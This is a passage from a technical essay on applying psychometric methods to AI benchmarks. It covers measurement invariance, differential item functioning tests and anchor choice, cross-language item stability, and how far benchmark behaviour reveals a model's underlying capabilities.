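Using a single number also assumes that one capability explains a model's scores on all the benchmarks. If a model is excellent at coding and poor at understanding images, its index depends on how many benchmarks of each kind it took. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges a related problem, which is that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions and answers are the same. Suppose a model's results imply an index of 140 on a coding benchmark and 150 on an equally informative mathematics benchmark. The combined estimate is 145, but it falls to about 143 if somebody publishes the coding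 benchmark as two halves.

Using the results on individual questions would remove this problem, and the paper recommends it as a next step. The paper used averages because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question, and averages let it cover a wider range of tasks. Even with question-level data, the evaluator would still have to decide how many coding questions and how many mathematics questions a measure of general capability should contain.

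## Testing whether tasks work the same way for different agents

Item response models usually give each task one difficulty and one discrimination for all agents. If a task is easier for one developer's agents than for another developer's equally capable agents, no single difficulty is right for both groups, and using one causes errors in the capability estimates. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, or DIF. They test for such failures of measurement invariance either by comparing whole factor models across groups or by checking one task at a time.

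### Four levels of invariance

Factor analysis suits tasks with continuous scores. It models an agent's score on a task as

X = α + λθ + ε

The intercept α is the expected score of an agent with capability θ = 0. The loading λ is how many points the score rises per unit of capability, and the residual ε is everything else that affects the score. Each task has its own intercept, loading and residual variance. The evaluator fits the model to every group and then requires these values to be equal across groups, one kind at a time.

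| Level | What is equal across groups | What the evaluator can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tasks depend on which capabilities | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How much capability varies within each group, and how it relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' average capability |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | Individual agents' scores, whatever their group |

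If the residuals are normally distributed, strict invariance satisfies Meredith's definition.

Suppose a task's score under harness X is 40 + 10θ + ε. If the score under harness Y is 40 + 5θ + ε, the loadings differ. A 5-point gap between two agents then corresponds to half a unit of capability under X but a whole unit under Y. If the score under Y is instead 34 + 10θ + ε, only the intercepts differ. Gaps between agents mean the same under both harnesses, but every agent scores 6 points lower under Y. An evaluator who tested some agents under X and others under Y, and ignored the difference in intercepts, would underestimate the second group's capability by 0.6 units.

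Differences in residual variance matter when the evaluator applies a pass mark. Suppose the residual has a standard deviation of 4 points under X and 8 under Y, with everything else equal. An agent with θ = 1 has an expected score of 50 under both, but its chance of reaching a pass mark of 60 is 0.6% under X and 10.6% under Y.

At each level, the evaluator checks whether the added constraint makes the model fit the data noticeably worse. A chi-squared test can check this, but it detects trivial differences when there are thousands of agents and misses large ones when there are twenty. Many researchers therefore also use the comparative fit index (CFI), and treat a fall of more than 0.01 as evidence against invariance.

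For tasks scored pass or fail, thresholds replace intercepts. In the two-parameter model, equal loadings correspond to equal discriminations, and if loadings are equal, equal thresholds correspond to equal difficulties. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) points out that the Rasch model's constant difficulties are a special case of measurement invariance.

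### The Mantel-Haenszel test

An evaluator can check a single pass/fail task for DIF without fitting a model. The Mantel-Haenszel test sorts agents into strata by total score and compares the groups within each stratum. Here are invented results for one task and 80 agents:

| Stratum | A passes | A fails | B passes | B fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low total score | 12 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 3.50 |
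| High total score | 18 | 2 | 14 | 6 | 3.86 |

In the low stratum, the odds of passing are 12/8 for group A and 6/14 for group B, so the odds ratio is 3.50. The test combines the strata, each with N = 40 agents, into a common odds ratio:

Σ(A passes × B fails / N) / Σ(A fails × B passes / N) = (4.2 + 2.7) / (1.2 + 0.7) = 3.63

A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.3 to 10, and the test gives p = 0.03. Among agents with similar total scores, those in group A are therefore more likely to pass this task, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

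Group A's advantage on the task doesn't show that A is more capable overall, because the test compares only agents with similar totals. The test also doesn't explain the advantage. The task's instructions may follow a format that only A's developer uses in training, or the task may require a skill that A's agents have more of. If that skill is part of the claim, the advantage is no reason to remove the task.

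Broad strata can also create false DIF, because A's agents may be more capable than B's even within the low-scoring stratum. This alone would produce a ratio of 3.63 only if A's agents were about 1.3 units ahead on the Rasch scale within each stratum. Narrower strata reduce this risk but leave fewer agents in each.

The common odds ratio can also hide DIF that changes direction. If B's agents had passed 18 times and A's 14 times in the high stratum, the common ratio would be only 1.26, even though the task strongly favoured A among weak agents and B among strong ones. A logistic regression that lets the group difference vary with total score can detect this pattern.

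### Only contrasts between tasks are identifiable

Matching agents by total score assumes that the other tasks treat the two groups alike, at least on average. The results can't confirm this assumption. Suppose A leads B by 1 logit on task 1 and by 0 on task 2. A logit is a unit of log-odds, and also the unit of capability in the Rasch model. At least three explanations fit these results equally well:

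| A's lead in capability | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 logit easier for A | Same for both |
| 1 | Same for both | 1 logit harder for A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 logits easier for A | 0.5 logits harder for A |

In general, group A's lead over another group on a task equals its lead in capability minus any extra difficulty the task has for A. The results determine only this difference, so each group has its own arbitrary zero on the capability scale.

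In every explanation, task 1 is 1 logit easier for A relative to task 2. Bechger and Maris (2015) build their test on contrasts like this one in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*. They define DIF for pairs of tasks because the data identify relative difficulties but not the difficulty of any single task. Their calculation closely resembles Lord's test, an older test of single tasks, but it supports a different conclusion. The evaluator can say that the relative difficulty of tasks 1 and 2 differs between agents, but not which task is biased.

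### Choosing anchor tasks

To compare the groups' capabilities, the evaluator has to assume that at least one task, called an anchor, works the same way for both. Suppose group A leads group B by 1 logit on tasks 1, 2 and 3 and ties with it on tasks 4 and 5.

| Anchor | A's lead in capability | Tasks with DIF |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 4 and 5, which disfavour A |
| Tasks 4 and 5 | 0 | 1, 2 and 3, which favour A |
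| The average of all five | 0.6 | All five |

One common method, purification, tests each task against all the others, removes from the anchor the tasks with the most DIF, and repeats. In this example it would remove tasks 4 and 5. *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that doesn't require choosing particular tasks in advance. The evaluator tries different values for A's lead, works out how much DIF each value implies for each task, and picks the value that makes the DIF most unequal across tasks, as measured by the Gini index. For the leads of 1, 0 and 0.6 in the table, the Gini indices are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, so this method also gives A a lead of 1.

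Both methods tend to attribute DIF to a minority of tasks. This is sensible if DIF comes from rare accidents, such as a mistranslated question. But if A's developer had trained its models on tasks 1, 2 and 3, the correct anchors would be tasks 4 and 5, and both methods would count the benefit of that training as capability. The problem is circular because the evaluator needs to know which tasks are fair before they can identify the others.

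Information from outside the response matrix can help an evaluator choose anchors. If the evaluator suspects contamination, the anchors could be tasks written after both groups' training ended. If the suspected cause is an instruction format, the evaluator could fine-tune a copy of one model on unrelated tasks in that format and see which of the battery's tasks become easier. Tasks whose difficulty doesn't change would make better anchors. Sühr and colleagues mention a related technique, fine-tuning all models on the test task so that they have had similar preparation.

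When the groups are test conditions instead of sets of agents, the evaluator can run the same agents in both. If the claim treats capability as the same in both conditions, the lead is 0 by definition and every remaining gap is an effect of the condition. This works for a claim about arithmetic that should hold under any harness, but not for comparing arithmetic in English and Swahili if the claim allows a model to be better in one language than the other.

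### Tests made for people

Personality questionnaires provide the clearest evidence that invariance can fail between people and language models. Most studies use the Big Five, a theory that describes personality by five broad traits. One question asks respondents how much they agree that they are "inventive" and find "clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, this question had a loading of 0.60 on the trait of open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variance in the answers. Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times and found a loading of 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6% of the variance. None of the question's loadings on the five traits reached 0.3, the level they counted as substantial.

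This example isn't a formal test of equal loadings. It treats 100 runs of one model as 100 individuals, and the researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 questions because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. But the failure is still basic, because if a question is only weakly related to the trait it is meant to measure, we can't use the average answers to tell whether GPT-4 or people have more of that trait.

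*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) summarises earlier studies with similar results. Models tended to agree with statements whatever their content, and their answers did not form the five expected clusters. The questionnaires still had high internal consistency, but this isn't evidence that they measure a trait, because a model that agrees with everything can produce the same consistency when the questions are worded in the same direction.

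Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested a more favourable case, in which models received information about real people, including their answers to other surveys, and predicted each person's answers to a Big Five questionnaire. Richer information made the predictions more accurate. One model, Gemma-4-31B-it, reproduced the expected five clusters whatever information it received. But no comparison between people and models reached metric invariance, and more than half of the questions had significantly different loadings, which were often stronger for the models. By the rules in the table of levels, these predictions can't support comparisons of average traits, even when the general structure matches.

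In a second dataset, even the human answers did not form five clean clusters, so some failures of invariance may come from the questionnaire or the sample rather than the models.

The evidence is less direct for exams and other tests of ability. OpenAI compared GPT-4's results on the SAT, the GRE and other exams with the distribution of human scores. Sühr and colleagues object that a shared score scale doesn't show that the questions measure the same ability in people and models. They cite McCoy and colleagues (2023), who found that language models do better when the correct answer is a common string of text. How common the string is should have little effect on how hard a calculation is for a person, so two questions that are equally hard for people can differ in difficulty for a model.

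A reasoning task in Zhang and Ma's study shows that the same question can measure different things in different agents. Psychologists test for anchoring, a bias towards a number one has just seen, by showing people a high or low number and then asking how many countries there are in Africa. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, in 99.95% of cases. The question measures susceptibility to anchoring in people who don't know the answer, but in this model it measures knowledge of geography. The absence of an effect therefore doesn't show that the model would resist the bias on a question it couldn't answer.

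### Do task parameters survive translation?

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether a benchmark's task parameters stay the same after translation. They ran 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions in seven languages from Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They then fitted separate item response models for each language.

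Their main measure is Kendall's W, which is 1 if the questions rank in the same order in every language. The MMLU figures are ranges across six subject areas.

| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| W for difficulty (Rasch model) | 0.544 | 0.514 to 0.659 |
| W for guessing (three-parameter model) | 0.408 | 0.365 to 0.547 |
| W for discrimination (two-parameter model) | 0.185 | 0.134 to 0.319 |
| Tested questions with significant DIF | 48.3% | 31.8% |
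| Average shift in difficulty | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

Difficulty transfers moderately well across languages, but discrimination hardly transfers at all. With random rankings, W would average 0.09 for 11 languages and 0.14 for seven, so in at least one area of MMLU the discriminations agree no better than chance. Estimation error explains only part of this disagreement. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves within one language, the MGSM discriminations from the two halves had a rank correlation of 0.61, compared with an average of 0.10 between languages.

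The researchers also checked whether similar European languages had inflated the agreement on difficulty. When they removed all the Indo-European languages, W for MGSM rose from 0.544 to 0.560, and they concluded that there was no inflation. But W tends to be higher with fewer languages, and only five of the 11 remained. The average rank correlation between pairs of languages, which can be calculated from W, doesn't have this problem. It falls from 0.50 to 0.45 for MGSM and from 0.52 to 0.41 for MMLU, so related languages do account for some of the agreement.

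The DIF tests compared each language with English. The anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages, which for MGSM meant 63 anchors and 187 tested questions. The share with DIF ranged from 34% to 63% across languages on MGSM, and from 21% for Spanish to 69% for Swahili on MMLU.

These figures depend on the anchors, which the researchers chose from the same results. A question looks stable if its difficulty changes about as much as that of most others, so if translation made most questions harder, the anchors would probably be harder too. Choosing the most stable questions as anchors also leaves the less stable ones for testing, which raises the share found to have DIF. If none of the MGSM anchors has DIF, the share across all 250 questions is about 36%, not 48%.

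Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from particular questions rather than whole languages. But their test could not have detected a shift that affected every question equally, because putting each language on the English scale removes any shift common to the anchor questions. The large difference between Spanish and Swahili also suggests that the language matters. Their evidence does support checking translated questions one by one, since an evaluator could retranslate or remove the ones that shift.

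Scientific questions kept their order of difficulty better than other questions did, so the researchers describe them as more stable. But science and mathematics questions also had the highest rate of DIF on MMLU, 45.1%, compared with 23.5% for the humanities. Both results are possible because questions that vary widely in difficulty can keep their order even when the difficulty of individual questions shifts a lot. Shifts are also easier to detect on questions that some models pass and others fail, which could explain some of the difference in DIF rates.

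Translation affected model rankings less than it affected the task parameters. The researchers chose half of the questions by their difficulty in one language and used them to rank new models in another. The median correlation between these rankings and the full benchmark's was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on MMLU. Choosing questions by average accuracy worked equally well, so this result doesn't depend on item response theory. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may have less trouble with Swahili or Telugu.

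A difference in raw scores between languages isn't enough to establish DIF. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave psychological questionnaires to six models in eight languages. On 43 of 112 subscales, scores in other languages differed from the English scores by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum score. The translation may have changed the questions, or the models may express different traits in different languages. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares Chinese and English answers question by question, but doesn't treat the differences as conventional DIF because it doesn't match the answers on an underlying trait.

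### Why models are an awkward population

Psychometricians usually apply these tests to large samples of people who answer independently, but there are far fewer language models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tests for DIF on HarmBench, a benchmark of whether models refuse harmful requests, by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. No other named developer had enough models for a stable comparison. Even with these numbers, for a question that half the models in each group pass, a difference would have to be about 2 logits, or an odds ratio of about 8, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Failing to find DIF in such a small sample is therefore weak evidence of invariance.

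Models are also related by descent, like the modified copies on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A formula from survey statistics, which Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) quote in *GYROval*, gives the factor by which this inflates the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of models in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. Suppose the 80 agents in the Mantel-Haenszel example came from 16 families of five, with ρ = 0.5. The design effect would be 3, so the 80 agents would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The confidence interval for the odds ratio would widen from 1.3–10 to about 0.6–22, and the evidence of DIF would no longer be statistically significant.

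One remedy is to resample whole model families instead of single models when calculating confidence intervals, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does with 53 models. Contreras left out one developer at a time from a factor analysis of 25 models' answers to a new questionnaire. Most results barely changed. But without OpenAI's four models, the similarity of the loadings on a verbosity factor fell to 0.61, well below the 0.95 needed to count as equivalent, so that factor partly reflects how OpenAI's models differ from the rest.

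The available models aren't a random sample either. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. Commercial models may therefore be more heavily selected than the open models they are compared with.

Finally, the evaluator chooses whether to group models by developer, size, access, base model or training data. Researchers also differ on the unit, with some treating one model as an individual and others treating its repeated runs as a population. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so fine-tuning a model on law would raise its average much more than fine-tuning it on chemistry. A test that groups models only by developer could miss this effect.

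Some methods look for groups in the results themselves. Rasch mixture models, for example, divide test-takers into classes and allow task difficulties to differ between them. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related approach to place 1,348 models and 5,761 questions from the reasoning benchmark BBH on a map. Questions close together on the map often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". This pattern would be expected if some models favour "Yes" and others "No", a division that an evaluator comparing developers might never think to test. Across four benchmarks, the pattern was stronger when the scorer used option labels such as A and B than when it used the text of the options.

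DIF found on one benchmark may not carry over to another, so an evaluator can't estimate a model family's disadvantage once and apply the same correction to every benchmark. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) compares model families' average scores on all questions with their averages on anchor questions alone. For the same Gemma models, using only the anchors raised the average by 2.04 points on MMLU but lowered it by 0.51 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

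### Whether valid comparison needs invariance

Strict invariance rarely holds in practice, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, argue that invariance tests count against the measures most useful for comparing groups. When a group's average is near the end of a closed scale, its members' answers can't vary much. This lowers correlations and loadings, which they say researchers misread as evidence that the questions don't work in that group.

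A pass/fail benchmark task has a variance of 0.25 if 50% of agents pass it, but only about 0.05 if 95% do. If frontier models pass nearly every task and older models pass half, a factor analysis could find different loadings for the two groups simply because the frontier models have reached the ceiling. Item response models reduce this problem because they account for pass rates flattening near 100%, but they can't restore the missing information.

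Welzel and colleagues recommend checking instead whether group scores relate to outside measures as theory predicts. For example, if a coding benchmark puts A's agents ahead of B's, A's agents should also resolve more real software issues. Meuleman and colleagues (2022) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that this check already assumes comparable scores. If both the benchmark and the software issues come in a format that A's developer uses in training, the two measures will agree because they share a bias. The check is therefore more convincing when the outside measure doesn't share the suspected bias.

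Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) make a different objection in *Why Full, Partial, or Approximate Measurement Invariance Are Not a Prerequisite for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons*. They argue that when tasks have DIF, there are several reasonable ways to define the difference between groups, and statistics alone can't determine which is right. In the five-task example, A's average lead of 0.6 logits over the whole battery is a valid answer to a question about those five tasks, even if some of them favour A.

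Under partial invariance, the evaluator lets the parameters of the tasks with DIF differ between groups and keeps the rest equal, which in the example gives A a lead of 1. Robitzsch and Lüdtke see no general reason to prefer this. Tasks 4 and 5 no longer affect the estimated lead, even though they may test something the claim covers. Ignoring them removes an error if they favour B only because of a file format, but it changes which ability is being compared if the claim is about programming and they are the only tasks that involve debugging.

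Approximate invariance is another compromise, which allows every task a small amount of DIF and assumes that it averages out. If the DIF varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, then with 50 tasks the error in the difference between groups has a standard deviation of only about 0.04 logits. But if every task favours A by 0.3 logits, the error is 0.3 logits however many tasks there are, and it can't be detected from the response matrix.

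The level of invariance needed also depends on the comparison. Didenko and colleagues measured the cultural values that 20 models express, and gave 11 of them the same questions in Russian. Changes in topic, role, language and temperature moved scores by more than 20% of the scale but largely preserved the models' order. A user who only wants to know which of two models leans further towards one value can tolerate such shifts, but a regulator who applies a fixed limit to scores can't. A stable order can still be unfair, because a bias in favour of one developer's models could be the same in every condition.

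An evaluator who can't justify one set of anchors can still report a range. If at least one of the five tasks works the same way for both groups, A's true lead must equal its lead on that task, which is either 0 or 1. Apart from sampling error, this rules out B being more capable, even if the evaluator doesn't know which task is fair.

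## Judging how far behaviour reveals inner capability

A battery can treat every agent alike and still leave open what the scores reveal about any one of them. Suppose an agent finds the fault in 90 of 100 short programs, with a suitable harness and an accurate scorer. An evaluator might draw any of these conclusions:

| Conclusion | What it needs beyond the scores |
|---|---|
| The agent will find about 90% of faults in further programs from the same source | A random sample of programs, and the same agent and conditions |
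| The agent would find most faults in programs of up to 500 lines | Results at many lengths, with everything else about the programs comparable |
| The agent finds faults by working out the value of each variable | Tests on which other methods would give different answers, or changes made inside the model |

Strong evidence for one of these conclusions can be weak evidence for another. For example, an evaluator might know exactly how an agent's success falls with program length without knowing what method the agent uses.

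### Capability as a disposition

The middle conclusion is about a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under given conditions. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something hit it hard enough. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that capabilities are dispositions too. To measure one, the evaluator has to decide which features make a task demanding, measure those features without looking at the agent's results, and then vary them to see how the chance of success changes.

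An average score doesn't contain this information. Here are invented results for two agents:

| Agent | 50 lines | 200 lines | 800 lines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 80% | 32% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Agent A is better for short programs and B for long ones. B's failures must also come from something other than length, and the evaluator has yet to find what. Voudouris and colleagues compare an average benchmark score to a crude way of measuring the temperature of tea. Someone dips in a piece of chocolate, a few hands and some tubes of unknown liquid, counts 5 reactions out of 8, and reports a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea produces more reactions, but the figure also depends on which objects were used. They criticise item response models on similar grounds when the models infer difficulty only from agents' results, but accept models that tie difficulty to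 measured features of the task.

Voudouris and colleagues hope that measured dispositions will let evaluators predict performance on tasks that are too dangerous to run. The evaluator would vary the same demands in harmless tasks and extrapolate. But the relationship between demands and performance may change outside the tested range. Agent A's score falls 18 points when programs grow from 50 to 200 lines. If it fell another 18 points at the next fourfold increase, the agent would score 62% at 800 lines, but it scores 32%.

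Measuring a disposition within the tested range doesn't require knowing the mechanism behind it, but knowing the mechanism would be one of the few good reasons to trust an extrapolation beyond that range.

### What a failure can mean

An agent that fails to name the faulty line in a program may be unable to find the fault. It may also have found the fault but counted lines from 0 when the answer key counts from 1. Or the harness may have cut the file short, or the agent may have rewritten the program instead of attempting the task. The score is the same in each case, but clearer instructions would help only with the line numbering, and a better harness only with the shortened file.

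Cognitive scientists separate competence, the knowledge or capacity a system has, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction, from Noam Chomsky's linguistics, to machine failures. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface, so they have knowledge that their clumsiness hides. A test that avoids such a limit can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which is much better evidence against a capacity for language than his inability to speak.

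Firestone describes several apparent differences between people and image classifiers that shrank once researchers allowed for such constraints:

- Tiny changes to an image can make a network call a cat a dog, while people notice nothing. Elsayed and colleagues made the altered images fool networks that saw them through a model of the human retina. The cats then looked more like dogs to people too, who often misclassified them after a brief glimpse.
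- Networks confidently label some abstract patterns "crossword puzzle". Zhou and Firestone gave people only the labels available to the network, and they agreed with its choices more often than chance would predict.
- People recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit the networks, Funke and colleagues found the same collapse.

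In the last case, a fair comparison needed different tasks for people and machines. Giving each model its own harness follows the same logic.

One difference between people and networks remained. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on simple visual relations. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched, or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. People find that judgement easy when given the same two answers to choose from. Firestone concludes that the networks' failure reflects a real lack of capability. His conclusion depends on how complete his list of constraints is, just as a pre-run audit depends on how complete its list of behaviours is, and it applies only to networks of that design with that training.

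*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that it is also unfair to score machines against an inflated picture of what people can do. An agent that misses 30% of faults looks poor beside an imagined programmer who misses none. The remedy is to give real programmers the same programs and time limit.

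### Whether success shows more than failure

Both success and failure on a task are ambiguous evidence of capability. Many evaluators treat only failure as inconclusive, reasoning that an agent that did something must be able to do it. But a successful agent may have recalled the answer, used a shortcut that happens to work on these tasks, or guessed. How much either result shows depends on how often capable and incapable agents would pass. The table uses invented pass rates and starts from a 50% chance that the agent has the capability.

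| Set-up | Capable agents pass | Incapable agents pass | Chance of capability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, good harness | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Published tasks, good harness | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| New tasks, poor harness | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

The common view that a pass is strong evidence of capability and a failure is weak evidence against it is right when the tasks are new and the harness is poor. It is wrong for published tasks, whose answers may be in the training data. On those tasks, a pass barely changes the estimate of capability, while a failure lowers it a lot, because the agent failed even though it might have been able to recall the answer.

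The evidence required also depends on how the claim is worded. "This agent can find such faults under some conditions" is true if the agent does so under even one set of conditions without recall or a shortcut, however often it fails elsewhere. A few successes can't establish that "this agent finds such faults reliably", and frequent failures under the stated conditions refute it. Safety evaluators often need to reject a claim of the first kind, so they can't rely on failures from one prompt and one harness.

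*AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines a much stricter rule, which some scientists recommend because people tend to attribute minds too readily. Under this rule, behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive capability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. In Rushing's formulation, behaviour and capability are probabilistically independent if the feature is absent.

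Behaviour is evidence of capability unless the evaluator is certain that the feature that makes passing depend on capability is missing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the feature is present, in which case capable agents pass 90% of the time and others 5%. If it is absent, all agents pass half the time. Overall, capable agents then pass 58% of the time and others 41%, so if an agent had a 50% chance of being capable before the test, one pass raises that chance to 59%.

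### Success when the agent tries

Attempts also matter to the meaning of "capability". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On their account, which doesn't assume that models have intentions, a model counts as trying to find a fault in a program if that aim best explains its output. One test is whether its answer changes after relevant edits to the program but not after irrelevant ones. A model told to answer "line 5" for every program isn't trying to find the fault, even when the fault is on line 5.

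The definition separates how often an agent attempts a task from how often its attempts succeed, which a pass rate combines. If an agent declines 40 of 100 tasks and solves 54 of the other 60, its pass rate is 54%, but it succeeds in 90% of its attempts. As with METR's discarded runs, the 90% is a fair estimate of its capability only if it would have done equally well on the tasks it declined.

The behavioural test of trying can also misclassify genuine attempts as non-attempts. An agent that examines every program carefully but can't find any faults might always answer "line 1". Relevant edits don't change its answer, so the test classifies its runs as non-attempts, and the evaluator discards the failures that show it lacks the capability. A high success rate among a few remaining attempts is therefore weak evidence of capability.

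Philosophers have long objected to definitions of this kind. Someone with a severe phobia of spiders would pick one up if she tried, but she can't bring herself to try, so it seems wrong to say she is able to. Similarly, training might stop a model from ever attempting a harmful task, whatever the prompt, even though it would succeed if it tried. One reply is to also require that some course of action open to the agent would lead to success. For a model, this could mean that some practical prompt or harness produces the behaviour. If only further training does, the evaluator can say that the model as deployed lacks the capability, but anyone able to retrain the model could restore it.

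Voudouris and colleagues define a capability by how success varies with a task's demands, and a propensity by how behaviour varies with incentives, such as signs that somebody is watching. An evaluator using these definitions doesn't have to decide whether the agent was trying in each run, but still has to know which features are demands and which are incentives. For example, telling an agent that a task is important might make it more willing to work on the task, but might also prompt it to check its answer, which makes success easier.

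### Separating goals from skill

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this problem. They consider an agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every possible situation, and try to divide it into a goal and a planner, which turns goals into actions. The planner represents the agent's skill, including its mistakes. Even complete knowledge of the policy doesn't determine the division. For the agent that finds 90% of faults, all of these explanations predict exactly the same behaviour:

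| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Find every fault | Good, but makes some mistakes |
| Do exactly what it does, including each wrong answer | Perfect |
| Avoid doing exactly what it does | Always picks the worst action for its goal |
| None | Follows a fixed rule |

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner, and show that this doesn't help:

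1. Any correct pair of goal and planner generates the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself.
2. The perfect planner in the table needs only a few lines of code, which pick whatever action the goal rewards most. Its goal needs the description of the policy and a few more lines, which reward whatever action the policy takes. This pair is therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible.
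3. The same is true of the last two rows, so simplicity can't rule out any of these three odd explanations.
4. The sensible explanation has to specify a real goal and a realistic pattern of mistakes, so it is probably longer.

The proof leaves room for other evidence. An evaluator can tell the agent to pursue different goals and see which parts of its behaviour stay the same. This helps only if we assume that instructions change the goal but not the skill, since a planner could behave differently under each instruction. Evaluators also know something about how developers trained the agent, and a model trained for months to fix software probably isn't trying to give wrong answers. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions can separate skill from goal, but argue that they have to come from outside the behaviour, like an anchor task in a test for DIF.

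For ordinary coding tasks, evaluators can usually assume that the agent is trying to do what the prompt asks. This assumption is weaker when the agent has been trained to decline similar requests, as in many tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Whether a latent capability exists

Evaluators can disagree about what θ refers to even when they agree on its value. Borsboom's *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* sets out the main positions as they apply to intelligence. Realists hold that intelligence exists apart from any test and causes people's answers. Operationalists hold that the word means only the procedure that produces the score. On another view, which Cronbach and Meehl made influential in 1955, a concept gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a set of lawful relations to other concepts and to observations.

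A strict operationalist can't say that the contaminated coding benchmark fails to measure coding ability, because on that view the benchmark's score defines the term. On Borsboom's causal account it does fail, because memory rather than coding ability produces the differences in scores. It also fails on a nomological account if its scores don't relate as expected to other measures of coding. On Samuel Messick's and Michael Kane's accounts, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores and depends on the evidence for that interpretation. The same scores could then be valid for predicting performance on that website's exercises but not for deciding whether to use the model as a programmer.

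Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that the causal account is too demanding for research on language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond producing the relevant behaviour. He considers whether researchers could find the attribute inside the model, but notes that they have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about a particular place. He also rejects calling capability benchmarks meaningless, because people find talk of capabilities useful for predicting what models do. Messick's and Kane's approach avoids the question of whether such attributes exist, but he thinks it gives little help in deciding what "reasoning" is.

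Freiesleben therefore recommends specifying a network before writing any benchmark. He starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them and a general factor at the top. If the network predicts that a reasoning benchmark will correlate strongly with planning and weakly with factual recall, but the results show the opposite, then either the benchmark or the network is wrong. The correlations don't show which.

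Borsboom objects that psychologists' nomological networks are too vague to fix what a term means, and calls them "nomological sketchwork". Freiesleben replies that psychologists have been held back by the difficulty of giving the same people many tests, whereas one model can take any number. More tests would give a richer network, but different factor structures could still imply the same correlations. A network borrowed from human psychology also may not fit models at all. Freiesleben accepts this and defends the human network mainly as a way to keep "reasoning" close to its everyday meaning.

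How much an evaluator needs to assume about θ depends on how they use it. An evaluator who only wants to predict scores on similar tasks can treat θ as just a convenient summary of past scores. A developer who expects that improving a model's reasoning will raise its scores on law, medicine and coding together is making a causal claim, which such a summary can't support.

### Factors across many agents and the workings of one

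Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) defend realism about latent variables, but they argue that a factor that explains differences between people doesn't necessarily describe a process in any one person's head.

These invented scores illustrate the point for AI models:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 30 |
| Medium | 60 | 50 |
| Large | 80 | 70 |
| Medium, after extra training on code | 75 | 49 |

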